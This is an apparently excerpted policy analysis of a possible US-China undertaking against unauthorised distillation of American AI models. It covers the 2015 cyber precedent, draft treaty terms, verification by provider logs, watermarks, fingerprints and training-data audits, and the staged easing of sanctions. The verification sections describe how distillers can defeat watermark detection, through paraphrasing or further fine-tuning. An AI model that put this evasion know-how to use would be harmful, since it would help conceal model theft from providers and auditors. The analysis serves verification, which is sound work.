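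The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The two governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, had expected that round to cover the grading of AI risks, incident reporting and the involvement of other countries, but its commentary, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, didn't mention distillation. As far as is publicly known, the governments did not include distillation in any text they agreed in September or November.

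### The 2015 undertaking on commercial hacking

China and the United States have made a similar promise before. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage. According to the White House fact sheet, they also agreed to respond promptly to each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, and ministers would meet twice a year to review those responses. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage, so a government accused of stealing an aircraft design could say that it wanted the design for its own armed forces.

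In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that intrusions by 72 groups it suspected of links to China had fallen by about 90% over two years. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye thought that Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of the hacking and American pressure had all contributed. That pressure included the indictment of five Chinese military officers in May 2014 and an executive order in April 2015 that allowed sanctions for commercial hacking.

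FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, so some hackers may have become harder to notice. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported attempts, starting the day after the announcement, to break into American technology and pharmaceutical companies.

In 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that China had continued to hack American companies for commercial gain. That December, US prosecutors charged two men they accused of working with China's Ministry of State Security, and American officials said the hacking violated the 2015 promise. China denied it. The promise may have helped to keep intrusions low for a year or two, but its effect is hard to separate from the causes that were already reducing them.

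China's promise offers several lessons for distillation. China made it under a specific threat, a few weeks after newspapers reported that Obama was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. The two governments had not agreed on how to decide what would count as breaking it, so the later American finding did not settle the question between them. Intrusions were also already falling before the promise, which makes its effect hard to measure. A promise on distillation would therefore need a count of incidents that starts well before it takes effect.

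The biggest difference from 2015 is who would have to stop. The main concern then was hackers working for the Chinese state, whom Xi could order to stop. The accused distillers are companies, and US agencies claim only that Beijing was "likely" aware of what they were doing. If the governments reused the 2015 wording for distillation, China could probably keep its promise by doing nothing. China would have to promise to stop companies from carrying out unauthorised distillation, as well as promising not to do it itself.

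Detection also differs, because a hacked company may never notice the intrusion, whereas Anthropic or its cloud partners can monitor every exchange with Claude. Breaking into a company's network is wrong whoever does it, but a provider may welcome a prompt from one customer and prohibit the same prompt from another, so a promise about distillation needs much more detail about permission.

### Terms that someone could test

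A developer could use the testable wording below as a draft. The deadlines are illustrative. "Barred answers" means answers obtained in breach of either of the first two terms, whether before or after the promise.

| Term | Vague wording | Testable wording |
|---|---|---|
| False identity | We will access foreign models properly. | We will open accounts only in our registered name and tell the provider who our ultimate parent is. |
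| Regional and ownership limits | We will respect providers' policies. | We will not send prompts, directly or through anyone else, to a model on the attached list if its provider's rules exclude us. |
| Training | We will not steal technology. | We will not use barred answers to train a model, grade its attempts or clean its training data. |
| Parties bound | This covers the company and its partners. | This binds our parent, every company that we or our parent control or at least half own, and any contractor that supplies training data. |
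| Existing data | We will handle past data responsibly. | Within 60 days we will list and seal all barred answers we hold. No later training run will use them. |
| Existing models | Our future models will be independent. | We will name every released model trained on barred answers and will not train new models on its outputs. |
| Exemptions | Legitimate research may continue. | We may use answers if the provider has licensed that use in writing, or if they come from a public dataset that we did not commission or supply. |
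| Records | We will keep appropriate records. | For three years we will keep the source, date and purchase records of every dataset that contains another model's answers. |
| Complaints | We will respond in a timely manner. | We will acknowledge a complaint in 3 working days, suspend any of our accounts it identifies in 5, and report our findings in 30. |

**Conduct.** The promise works better if each kind of conduct is a separate breach. Providers can't observe training, so if the promise barred only that, a developer caught with 5,000 false accounts could say that its engineers had used them for debugging. Moonshot allegedly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, and the second term would also cover that, whether or not Moonshot trained on the answers.

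The attached list could record each provider's rules on a fixed date, with perhaps 30 days' notice before a change takes effect. The promise shouldn't simply incorporate whatever terms a provider has in force at the time, because companies change their terms often, which was one of Maldonado's objections to the House bill.

**Parties.** The draft covers companies linked by control as well as by 50% ownership, because an ownership test alone would have the same gap as the Affiliates Rule. It also covers contractors, because a developer could otherwise buy saved exchanges from a reseller.

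**Existing data and models** are the hardest part to negotiate. Anthropic says its models' answers helped train three versions of Qwen, and nobody can simply delete their influence from a finished model. Alibaba also can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. A demand to withdraw the models would therefore punish the company without undoing much of the distillation.

If the promise left out existing models entirely, a developer could seal the answers it had collected from Claude, have its old model write millions of new ones, and train the next model on those. The draft bars this, but the ban would be very expensive for a developer that builds every model partly on the last. A plausible compromise is to allow the practice for a year with disclosure, though the developer would then keep much of what it gained. American officials would have to decide whether stopping future collection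 is worth letting the developer keep those gains.

Deleting the data would destroy the evidence of what the developer had collected. Sealing it instead would preserve that evidence, if both sides can agree on who controls access.

The developer would probably also want to make these promises without admitting wrongdoing. Moonshot, for example, denies that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and would be unlikely to sign an admission that they did. The terms on existing data could therefore apply only if the company finds barred answers, and the agreement could state that reporting them is not an admission of liability. American prosecutors might reasonably refuse to extend that protection to the use of forged identities or stolen cards.

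Licensed use is easy to exempt if the licence is in writing. Published datasets are harder, because a developer could pay a university laboratory to collect Claude's answers and post them online. The draft therefore doesn't exempt datasets that the developer commissioned or supplied. It still lets a developer use a dataset that a stranger collected improperly and published, which providers may dislike. A stricter rule would require Chinese developers to investigate the history of every public dataset, which American developers don't routinely do either.

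Providers would have duties too, since a developer can't investigate a bare claim that it made 23 million exchanges. A complaint should give dates, account identifiers and enough metadata for the developer to search its own systems. An outsider would need records to check the developer's answer, though how they could check it is a separate problem.

A testable promise from the Chinese state would commit a named regulator to open a case within 30 days of receiving a complaint with specified evidence, tell the complainant the result within 90 days, and publish the number of cases each year. A statement that "China opposes all forms of intellectual property theft" would commit it to almost nothing. A legitimate routing service could replace "we prevent misuse" with a promise to verify every business customer, give the customer's name to the provider on request, and delete exchanges after a fixed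 period.

### What China might ask for in return

**Lawful access** to American models is the most obvious request. Anthropic could, for example, sell Moonshot access to Claude through an account in Moonshot's own name that forbids training on Claude's answers. Access could begin with older models or with uses unrelated to AI development. But a developer that wants those answers as training data would gain little from such an account, so lawful access would mainly draw ordinary coding and research away from the resellers.

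Lawful access also wouldn't resolve the national security objection, which applies to honest customers too. After the September summit, Trump told reporters, "I'm not looking to open it up", and said that a country in the lead does not share, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He was speaking about AI in general, but the remark suggests that access would be hard to get. China blocks ChatGPT, so full access from Beijing would require changes on both sides.

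Chinese developers may want **computing power** more, especially Moonshot and Alibaba, which rely heavily on overseas data centres. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the November restrictions on those centres. But on 20 November Bessent welcomed the limits on remote access. The United States imposed them for reasons that go well beyond distillation, so a promise not to distil Claude would be a weak argument for lifting them altogether, though it might help a data centre get permission to keep serving one developer.

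China would probably also insist on reciprocity, because it complains that American companies distil Chinese models. This should be fairly easy to grant if the rule depends on the owner's permission. DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation, so an American start-up that trains on R1's answers already has permission. American companies would give up only the option of using false accounts to distil closed Chinese models, which would be hard to defend in public.

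Deciding who has broken the promise could be more contentious. Huxiu reports a similar disagreement over the incident channel, where China doesn't want Washington alone to define what counts as a serious threat. For distillation, China might ask American agencies to give a developer the evidence and time to reply before naming it publicly or proposing penalties. This request is reasonable, and meeting it would have made the September advisory more persuasive. American officials would want to keep the right to act immediately while a campaign is still running, and providers would certainly keep closing accounts without waiting.

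A deal covering all of this seems unlikely soon. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that a grand bargain or arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". It is easier to imagine a narrower exchange in which one developer with a lot to lose accepts terms like these and Chinese regulators publish the guidance that developers have asked for. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their trade truce runs out a few weeks later, on 10 January 2027.

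## How could compliance be verified?

Checking a developer's promise to stop distilling a model takes evidence from both the developer and the model's provider. The provider can see who queries its model but not what happens to the answers, while the developer knows what it trains on but has little reason to disclose improper training.

| Evidence | What it observes | Who must cooperate | How it can mislead | Tried on distillation? |
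|---|---|---|---|---|
| Providers' records | Prompts, accounts and payments | The provider | Well-hidden traffic looks like no traffic | Yes, but without a public outside review |
| Provenance tests | Traces of the teacher in a released model | The provider, if the test uses its watermark | Public text can leave the same traces, and further training can hide them | In laboratories |
| Audits of data and logs | What the developer trained on | The developer and Chinese regulators | The developer can leave datasets out | Not on an accused developer, as far as is known |
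| Inspections and interviews | Premises, machines and staff | The developer and China's Ministry of Commerce | Visitors see what the host shows them | No, but US officials inspect buyers of American goods |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Internal decisions and messages | An insider, or nobody | Outsiders can rarely check it | Probably, in the September advisory |

### What a fall in traffic means

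Providers' records are the only evidence that anyone has used against distillers on a large scale. These records can be specific enough to trace accounts to individual researchers, as Anthropic did with DeepSeek's. After a promise to stop unauthorised distillation, the obvious measure of compliance would be whether distillers' traffic falls.

Suppose Anthropic attributes 150 million exchanges to a developer in the three months before its promise and 5 million in the three months after. The developer may have stopped, but it may also have found resellers that are harder to detect, moved to Gemini, started buying exchanges that resellers had saved, or been blocked by Anthropic's new safeguards. Anthropic says those safeguards cut extraction sharply when no developer had promised anything, so a similar fall after a promise would be weak evidence that the developer had complied.

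Some of these explanations would produce different traffic patterns. If the developer has stopped, its traffic should fall at OpenAI and Google as well as at Anthropic, and so should the total traffic from reseller networks. If it has only hidden itself better, the traffic that Anthropic can link to it will fall, but similar prompts from unidentified customers will continue. Counting those prompts is difficult because, as *DistillGuard* points out, a provider can't tell a single distillation query from a legitimate one.

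The count also depends on the counting method. Providers would need to settle on a method before the promise takes effect and apply it to both periods, or better detection could look like a breach. An outside examiner could then recount a sample.

### How a watermark gets into a student

A language model normally uses a random number to pick between likely next words. A watermark replaces that number with one calculated from a secret key and the few words that came before. Readers can't see any difference, but someone with the key can check whether a text's word choices fit it. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method. Anthropic adopted this version to comply with the EU AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content.

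The watermark could also help to detect distillation, because a student that imitates enough marked answers picks up some of the same word choices. The leading test for this comes from Meta. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, describe how an examiner can run it using only text from the suspect model:

1. Ask the suspect model 1,900 questions in one subject, such as mathematics, and keep the first 512 tokens of each answer.
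2. Feed these answers to a small, unrelated model and calculate how training on them would change its weights.
3. Do the same with answers that the teacher wrote under its real key, and under 999 decoy keys it has never used for its customers.
4. Remove the changes that answers from ordinary, undistilled models would also cause, since these reflect the subject and format.
5. Rank the 1,000 keys by how closely the remaining change resembles the suspect's.

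The result is a p-value, the probability that an innocent model would do at least this well by chance:

p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well as the real key) / (1 + number of decoys)

If the real key comes first, p = 1/1,000. An innocent model would produce that result about once in a thousand tests.

Chang and colleagues tried the test on 1,200 distilled student models with 24 designs. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 79% of them when the watermark depended on the shortest stretch of preceding text and 45% when it depended on the longest. The best earlier method caught 29% and 1.3% in the same two cases. Many of the students the test missed had barely learned the mathematics. Those misses matter less because a failed distillation poses little threat.

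The next table gives results for the longest stretch, the hardest setting, at a false positive rate of 1%. The rows come from separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the distiller or examiner did | Distilled models detected |
|---|---|
| Distilled into one mid-sized student, all answers marked | 99% |
| Collected answers at a low temperature, which makes the teacher's wording more predictable | 51% |
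| Marked answers made up 10% or less of the training set | About 1%, no better than chance |
| Compressed the student to 8-bit numbers | 99% |
| Trained the student further by reinforcement learning | 93–100% |
| Fine-tuned the student further on multilingual mathematics | 4% |
| Fine-tuned the student further on general reasoning | 1% |
| Tested the student on code, although it had distilled mathematics | 4% |

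The signal also survived filtering in these experiments, where the distiller kept only 1,900 of the 5,000 answers it had collected. Further fine-tuning is a much bigger problem, because a distiller could defeat this test without trying to. Commercial developers routinely train on several sources, and in the experiment the extra training slightly improved the students' mathematics.

Paraphrasing the teacher's answers before training also hid the signal from the text-based test. A distiller can evade detection this way with little loss in performance, because in *DistillGuard*'s experiment a student trained on paraphrased answers did about as well as one trained on the originals.

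In both cases the watermark was still in the student's weights. After the further fine-tuning, a test that used the weights detected 95% to 100% of the students, again with a 1% false positive rate. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of many models, so an examiner could often get them without asking the developer. However, that test also used the exact answers the student had trained on. Anthropic could try the exchanges it recorded from suspected accounts, but it wouldn't know which of them the developer had kept for training.

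All the student models were small, with at most 8.2 billion parameters, and most of the results concern mathematics. Nobody appears to have published such a result for a commercial model from an accused developer.

### What Claude's own watermark could reveal

The campaigns that Anthropic described in September took place before it announced its watermark in August 2026. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) notes that planted signals can't help with answers collected before the provider began planting them. The watermark could therefore help check whether a future promise is kept, but it probably can't settle the accusations about Qwen 3.5 or Kimi K3.

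By early December Anthropic had extended the watermark to many older models, but its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that six of them may not carry it reliably if the customer changes settings such as the temperature. One of the six is Opus 4.6, which Zhipu allegedly turned to when Fable's defences held. The watermark is also sparse in code, because there is often only one correct next word, and code is among the outputs Chinese developers allegedly wanted most.

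It should now be easier to check an allegation that a developer forwards its customers' requests to Claude and passes off the answers as its own. If the developer still does this, the answers may carry Claude's watermark, which would not have to survive any training. Anthropic lets regulators, journalists and independent researchers apply to use its detector. A researcher could collect a few thousand long answers from the suspect service and compare them with answers from the same developer's published weights, run on the researcher's own computers. If only the service's answers carried the watermark, forwarding would be the likely explanation.

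Anthropic could change the watermark's key on the day a promise takes effect so that an examiner can tell an old breach from a new one, which a single key wouldn't allow. A model that matched only the old key would probably have learned from answers given before the promise, which the developer might have declared and sealed. A match with the new key would point to later answers.

A separate key for suspected proxy accounts would provide stronger evidence, since much less of their text should reach the public web. But Anthropic has assured customers that nothing in the watermark or its key identifies a user or an organisation. A separate key for suspects would weaken that assurance, and customers whom Anthropic had wrongly flagged would have reason to object.

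### Fingerprints and resemblance

A provider can also plant a stronger signal, usually called a fingerprint, and accept some loss of quality. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, start from an older scheme in which a secret key divides the vocabulary at each step into a green half and a red half, and the teacher leans towards green words. A student trained on its answers should then lean the same way. If g is the share of green words among n the student produces, an upper limit on the p-value is:

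p = exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²)

For example, if 55% of the words in a sample of 1,000 are green, the p-value is exp(−5), or about 0.007. At 51%, the same p-value requires 25,000 words. An examiner who can ask enough questions can therefore detect a faint signal.

Xu and colleagues improve the fingerprint by favouring green words to which a small stand-in model already assigns high probability, because a student learns those most readily. At the same teacher accuracy, this lowered the p-value on school mathematics from 0.09 to 0.01. The teacher can still lose a lot of accuracy. In tests on partly marked training sets, they used a strength at which the teacher solved only 52% of the problems, and the signal still weakened as the marked share fell. They suggest applying the fingerprint only to suspicious traffic, which would spare most customers but also leave the distiller with a mixture of marked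 and unmarked answers.

Other fingerprints seem to need less marked data. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) trained students on 1,000 examples and varied how many came from the marked subject, school mathematics. With 50 marked examples, or 5%, the student gave the fingerprint response to 57 of 100 test questions, above the threshold of 22. With no marked examples, it never gave that response. A sensitive fingerprint like this is harder to dilute, but a small amount of marked text that a developer picked up innocently could also trigger it.

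**Tests without a planted signal.** Other methods look for a general resemblance between student and teacher, so they could apply to models trained before August. *Poster* (2026) found that a single answer hardly distinguished distilled models from independent ones, but that pooling many answers separated the two groups perfectly. The study was small and preliminary, and the raw score doesn't give a false positive rate, so an examiner couldn't tell an accused company how often the method wrongly flags an independent model.

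A more basic fault of some classifiers is that they always name one of the candidate teachers. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* notes that one method, based on patterns of grammar, has no built-in way to answer "none of these". If its candidates are Claude, GPT and Gemini, it will attribute every student to an American model. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, use the student's weights as well as the teacher's API. This could make better use of the weights that Chinese developers publish, but they tested the idea on image models.

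Tests of whether one model's weights descend from another's have produced much better results. The test in *Witness Overlap* (2026) found 146 of 160 true descendants and wrongly flagged one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. Such a test doesn't detect distillation, since a distilled student has its own weights, but it could help verify one part of a developer's promise. If the developer has declared that an old model was trained on improper answers, the test could show whether a new model was secretly built from the old one's weights.

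### When an innocent model tests positive

Claude's answers appear widely on the public web, including in published training datasets. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that text quoting Claude can carry the watermark. A model trained on public text may therefore contain traces of Claude even if its developer never opened an account.

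A small share of such text probably wouldn't trigger the Meta test, which did no better than chance when a tenth or less of the training examples carried the watermark. A public fine-tuning dataset made up entirely of Claude's answers might trigger it. A developer whose promise exempts public datasets could train on such a dataset and test positive without breaking the promise.

How much a positive result should count depends on how often this happens. Suppose, for illustration, that an examiner thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer has broken its promise, and that the test detects 80% of breaches. If f is the share of compliant developers who also test positive, then:

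P(breach | positive) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × f)

It is easier to follow with 1,000 developers, of whom 300 have broken their promise and 700 have kept it.

| | f = 5% | f = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Developers in breach who test positive | 240 | 240 |
| Compliant developers who test positive | 35 | 280 |
| Chance that a positive result means a breach | 240/275 = 87% | 240/520 = 46% |
| Chance of a breach after a negative result | 60/725 = 8% | 60/480 = 13% |

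If a test wrongly flags 5% of compliant developers, a positive result is strong evidence of a breach. If it wrongly flags 40%, a developer who tests positive is still more likely to be innocent than guilty, even though the test detects breaches equally well in both cases.

The 0.1% and 1% rates in the experiments are for flagging models that have never learned from the watermarked text. The examiner needs f, the chance that the test flags a developer who has kept the promise. That can be much higher, because some of these developers will have learned from such text legitimately. If four in ten compliant developers had trained on a public dataset of Claude's answers, f could approach 40% however low the rates in the experiments were.

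Even the narrower error rate needs checking. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) trained innocent control students alongside distilled ones, and its test flagged the controls slightly more often than the intended 1%. *RedAct* (2026) treats a positive result as evidence of reuse, not proof, and recommends several controls, including a student trained on unmarked answers and a test with the wrong key.

A negative result can provide no evidence. The Meta test flagged 1% of distilled students that had been further fine-tuned on general reasoning, the same as its false positive rate. In that case, an examiner who initially put the probability of distillation at 30% would still put it at 30% after a negative result.

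A second piece of evidence helps if it is independent. In the weaker case above, suppose the examiner also finds a purchase record that is ten times as likely to exist if the developer is guilty as if it is innocent. The probability of guilt rises from 46% to about 90%. But if the examiner started at 30% because of Anthropic's complaint, treating that complaint as the second piece of evidence would count it twice.

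### Auditing the training data

An audit could avoid some of these problems because the auditor would search the training data for the answers themselves. The auditor would need access to the files and a list of every dataset used in training, with its source. The provider would supply passages from the disputed exchanges to search for.

*How Much Is Left Matters* (2026), a paper on whether test questions leak into training data, shows how well searching for known text can work when the whole dataset is available. It searched the training data of OLMo-2, an open model, for 15-word passages from the middle of 500 well-known mathematics problems. It found matches for 183 of the 346 problems long enough to search. With 25-word passages, which are very unlikely to match by chance, it found matches for 77 of the 219 problems that were long enough.

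Asking a model to recite its training data works less well. According to the same paper, one Qwen model could complete 54.6% of these problems word for word before DeepSeek trained it by distillation, and at most 3.4% afterwards. A developer's model could therefore have learned from Claude's answers but be unable to repeat any of them.

Exact searches fail if the developer has paraphrased or translated the text. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers, for example, translated the o1 answers they collected, so a search for the originals might miss half of a bilingual dataset. The auditor would have to search for translations and close paraphrases too, which would produce more accidental matches.

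A developer could also leave the improper dataset off the list. The auditor could compare the number of tokens declared with the amount of computing the developer used, or repeat a random stretch of the training run with the declared data and check whether the result matches the saved weights. Repeating part of a run is expensive, and the weights would never match perfectly because large computers don't produce identical results every time, but it could still expose a large omission. A few million undeclared exchanges in a dataset of trillions of tokens would be much harder to spot, so the auditor should concentrate on the fine-tuning stages, where those exchanges would make up a larger share of the data.

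Developers also train on answers written by their own models, so a developer whose training data resembles Claude's writing would naturally say that its own model produced it. An auditor could test this claim with inference verification, which checks whether a particular model produced a particular answer. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) rerun a recorded prompt with the same random seed on a separate, isolated server and compare the words. Small differences between computers are normal, but an answer from another model would differ far more. They designed the method to detect theft of a model's weights, so using it on distillation would be new. It also works only if the developer saved its prompts and seeds, which a promise could require for future training data but not for data the developer already holds.

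### End-use checks as a model for inspection

American officials already inspect some companies in China. BIS uses these visits, called end-use checks, to find out whether a foreign buyer is a reliable recipient of American goods and is following its licence terms. According to the U.S. Commerce Department, BIS can make the checks before it grants a licence or after the goods arrive, and can also check goods that needed no licence. BIS stations export control officers in seven places abroad, including Beijing.

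China's Ministry of Commerce decides whether a visit can go ahead. Under a 2004 understanding between the two governments, the ministry arranges the visits and its officials accompany the Americans. It also issues the end-user statements that American exporters generally need when they apply to ship controlled goods worth more than $50,000.

The company has a reason to cooperate, because if BIS can't complete a check, it can put the company on the Entity List or on its Unverified List of buyers it couldn't verify. In October 2022 BIS set a 60-day deadline, after which it would begin listing companies whose government had prevented a check. US officials said that Chinese cooperation improved afterwards, which is some evidence that Beijing will accept inspections when refusing them would hurt Chinese companies.

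Inspectors can compare a machine's serial number with the export documents, check whether the machine is where the buyer said it would be, and ask what it is for. This works fairly well for a chip-making tool the size of a bus, but less well for chips, which a company can move more easily. Inspectors also can't tell from looking at a room full of servers what data went through them last month.

End-use checks also depend on a transaction in goods that the EAR cover. A developer that collected Claude's answers through a reseller may have bought no such goods, so BIS would have no ordinary reason to visit. The data centres that developers rent in countries such as Malaysia are more promising sites for checks. Under the November rule, many operators need permission to keep serving large Chinese customers, and BIS could make access to a customer's training records a condition of that permission.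 The Malaysian authorities would then have a say in the access, and China's Data Security Law might not apply to records that were never in China.

**Interviews** could reveal things that documents don't. An inspector could ask five engineers separately how they built the same dataset and compare their answers with the purchase records. But the engineers would know what their employer wanted them to say and would be unlikely to speak freely with a manager or an official in the room. Their answers could match because they were true or because the engineers had rehearsed them.

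### Insiders and intelligence

Internal messages handed over by an employee, or intercepted communications, can provide evidence that no outside test can, such as a manager approving the purchase of Claude transcripts. Investigators can obtain both without the developer's consent, so they are especially useful when a company has prepared carefully for an audit.

As with the September advisory, though, the public couldn't check secret intelligence, and a government that wants to restrict a competitor has a reason to interpret it uncharitably. Reuters has found insiders willing to discuss Z.ai and Moonshot anonymously, but a former employee may have a grudge or know only part of what happened. Anyone in China who gave company records to a foreign government would risk prosecution, so the absence of whistleblowers would be poor evidence of compliance.

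Information from insiders may be most useful for directing an audit. If an insider names a dataset, an auditor can ask for it without revealing who named it, and can base any finding on what the files contain.

### An auditor both sides could accept

Neither side could reasonably trust the other to run these tests. Anthropic competes with the developers it accuses, and Chinese companies would see a BIS inspector as an agent of the government that wants to restrict them. A neutral panel is more plausible. The provider and the developer could each name one technical expert, and the two experts could choose a chair from a third country. The two companies would share the cost, and the experts would agree not to work for either company or its competitors for two years.

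**The provider's secrets** include its watermark key, detection methods and customers' conversations. The provider would have to give the panel the key before the developer released the model under examination. Otherwise, the provider could try 1,000 keys after the release and report the best match, so a match with a one-in-a-thousand probability of occurring by chance would be almost meaningless. The panel would generate the decoy keys itself.

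**The developer's secrets** include its data, training methods and unreleased models. To protect them, the panel could work at the developer's offices, on a computer without a network connection, and take away only the number of matches and the matching passages. It could also search hashes of both sides' passages instead of the text itself. Hashes are short codes that are identical when the text is identical but are hard to turn back into a long passage. This would also preserve most of the privacy of the provider's customers. Hashing finds only exact matches, so the panel would have to read the text to check for suspected paraphrases.

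Beijing would have to approve the arrangement under the Data Security Law. It might be more willing to do so if the files stayed in China and the panel reported to both companies instead of to the US Commerce Department. American officials would probably want the full report, and whether they receive it could be the hardest point to settle.

The draft promise gives a developer 30 days to answer a complaint, and a dispute procedure could start after that. These deadlines are also illustrative.

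| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provider complains, with dates, account identifiers and metadata |
| 30 | The developer reports what it found |
| 45 | Last day for either company to refer the case to the panel |
| 60 | Both hand over the records the panel asks for |
| 105 | The panel sends both companies a draft finding and its evidence |
| 120 | Both reply, and either may ask for one test to be repeated |
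| 135 | The panel issues its finding and publishes a summary |

The panel should be able to find a breach, find no evidence of one, or say that it can't decide. If it can't decide because one company withheld records, it should name that company. Without this rule, a developer could escape a finding by losing its logs, and a provider could make accusations without supporting them. The provider could keep closing suspicious accounts during the panel's review.

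The summary should also state which forms of evasion each test can withstand. Libon and colleagues warn that defences tested only against an unsophisticated copier can give auditors and regulators false assurance. "We found no watermark" means much less if the test fails after ordinary fine-tuning, and most readers wouldn't know about that weakness.

### What would justify confidence?

A breach is easier to establish than compliance. A convincing case would start with provider records that link a large body of traffic to the developer, not just to a reseller or a few employees. A properly controlled test would then show that a later model carries a watermark trace matching a key the provider introduced after the promise. The developer would also have had the chance to point to a public dataset that explains the trace. If the panel then found the disputed answers in the training files, or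 an invoice from a reseller, an innocent explanation would be unlikely. The files or the invoice might be enough even without the watermark, because they show how the developer got the data.

Confidence in compliance has to build over several model releases. Suspicious traffic should fall at all the main providers when counted the same way throughout, and the developer's list of datasets should pass random checks. Each new model should pass tests that use its weights, since tests that use only its text are easy to defeat. A year of such results would be good evidence that the developer had stopped distilling on a large scale. It couldn't rule out training on a few thousand carefully paraphrased answers, but that would matter much less.

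Even with full cooperation, the panel could examine only the models and computers it knew about. A developer could train a private model on improper answers at an undeclared site, then use that model to write training data for the one it released. These methods also wouldn't establish how much of a model's ability came from Claude, or whether officials in Beijing had approved the collection, unless someone produced the order. Nor would they show what a fully compliant developer's customers do with its models, which would matter to a US official worried about the Chinese military.

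## How could penalties be eased in step with compliance?

American officials could ease penalties in small steps, each after an independent panel had confirmed that the developer was keeping its promise. Most of the relief would be reversible. No distillation penalties are in place yet, so an agreement reached in December 2026 would have to rely on licences for chips and computing, access to American models, and the threat of designation.

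### What the United States could offer

| Relief | Who decides | Can they take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Holding off a threatened designation | Commerce or the Treasury | Yes, at any time |
| Suspending a distillation penalty, if one exists by then | Usually the agency that imposed it | Yes, and the penalty can return by default |
| Ending that penalty | The same agency, within any limits Congress sets | Only by starting again |
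| Letting an overseas data centre serve the developer | BIS | Yes, but the developer keeps models it has already trained |
| Licensing chip sales | BIS | Yes until delivery, hardly at all afterwards |
| Access to American models | The provider | Yes, but the developer keeps answers it has already collected |

Chip licences already come with conditions. When BIS began considering sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case in January 2026, it required independent testing in the United States before export and capped shipments to China at 50% of American sales, according to *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026). The government also took 25% of the value of each shipment. None of these conditions concerned the buyer's use of American models, though BIS could presumably add one that did.

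The Commerce Department can withdraw an export licence before the chips ship. In May, it could still have withdrawn its approvals for nearly 880,000 chips because none had left. Once a server reaches Shenzhen, the United States can refuse repairs and software updates, but the buyer still has a working machine.

Access to rented computing is easier to withdraw. Overseas data centres now need permission to serve large Chinese customers, and BIS could make those permissions short and renewable. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* warns that the November rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so Chinese developers might move their rented computing from Johor to the suburbs of Washington. That is a loophole if the aim is to deny them computing, but an American data centre would also be the easiest place to cut off a developer that had broken its promise.

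The value of easing penalties depends partly on Beijing. Esposito and Sergi report that China had indicated it would approve H200 purchases only in exceptional circumstances. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities have also told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws. Beijing could therefore stop a developer from using Claude even after the developer had earned lawful access to it.

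MacCarthy also describes American officials moving to bar government agencies and companies from using Chinese models. Airbnb reportedly uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. A promise not to exclude compliant developers from the American market might be worth more to Alibaba than an account with Anthropic.

### Suspending a penalty is not the same as ending it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the Affiliates Rule, which covers listed companies' subsidiaries, instead of repealing it. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) leaves the rule's text in place, so the restrictions return by default when the suspension ends. After a repeal, BIS would have to issue a new rule to restore them.

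Suspending a penalty gives a developer only limited relief, because the penalty could return. Crowell & Moring advises exporters who haven't yet updated their ownership checks to do so now, while the rule is still suspended. Suppliers would probably be just as cautious about a developer whose Entity List designation was suspended, and investors would value it as a company that could lose access to chips at short notice. Because a suspension keeps this pressure on the developer, American officials would want a long one before they ended the penalty, and the developer would want the penalty to end eventually.

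### Getting off a list

A company on the Entity List can ask the End-User Review Committee to remove it. The committee includes the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury. The company must give its reasons in writing, but the EAR don't set out exactly what it has to prove. In practice it has to persuade the committee that the grounds for listing it no longer apply.

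A majority of the committee can add a name, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. A single department can therefore block a removal, unless another takes the dispute to more senior officials and ultimately the president. A company whose removal request is denied can't use BIS's ordinary appeals process.

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) decides who comes off the list of blocked parties. A company can argue that the evidence was never good enough or that its circumstances have changed, and it can offer remedies such as a reorganisation or the resignation of a director. For example, OFAC sanctioned the Russian aluminium company Rusal in April 2018 because of its links to the businessman Oleg Deripaska, and lifted the sanctions in January 2019 after he agreed to cut his stake in its parent company from about 70% to below 45%. A distiller might similarly offer to seal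 the answers it improperly obtained and accept random checks of its training data.

An administration could promise relief in good faith and then be unable to deliver it because Congress can block it. A 2017 law on Russian sanctions gave Congress 30 days to review the decision to lift sanctions on Rusal. The House voted 362 to 53 against lifting them, and 57 senators sided with the House, three fewer than needed to proceed. In 2019 Congress barred Commerce from taking Huawei off the Entity List until the department certified that the company met certain conditions. The AI Overwatch Act, which a House committee approved in January 2026, would give both chambers 30 days to review licences for advanced chips and potentially block them, according to Esposito and Sergi.

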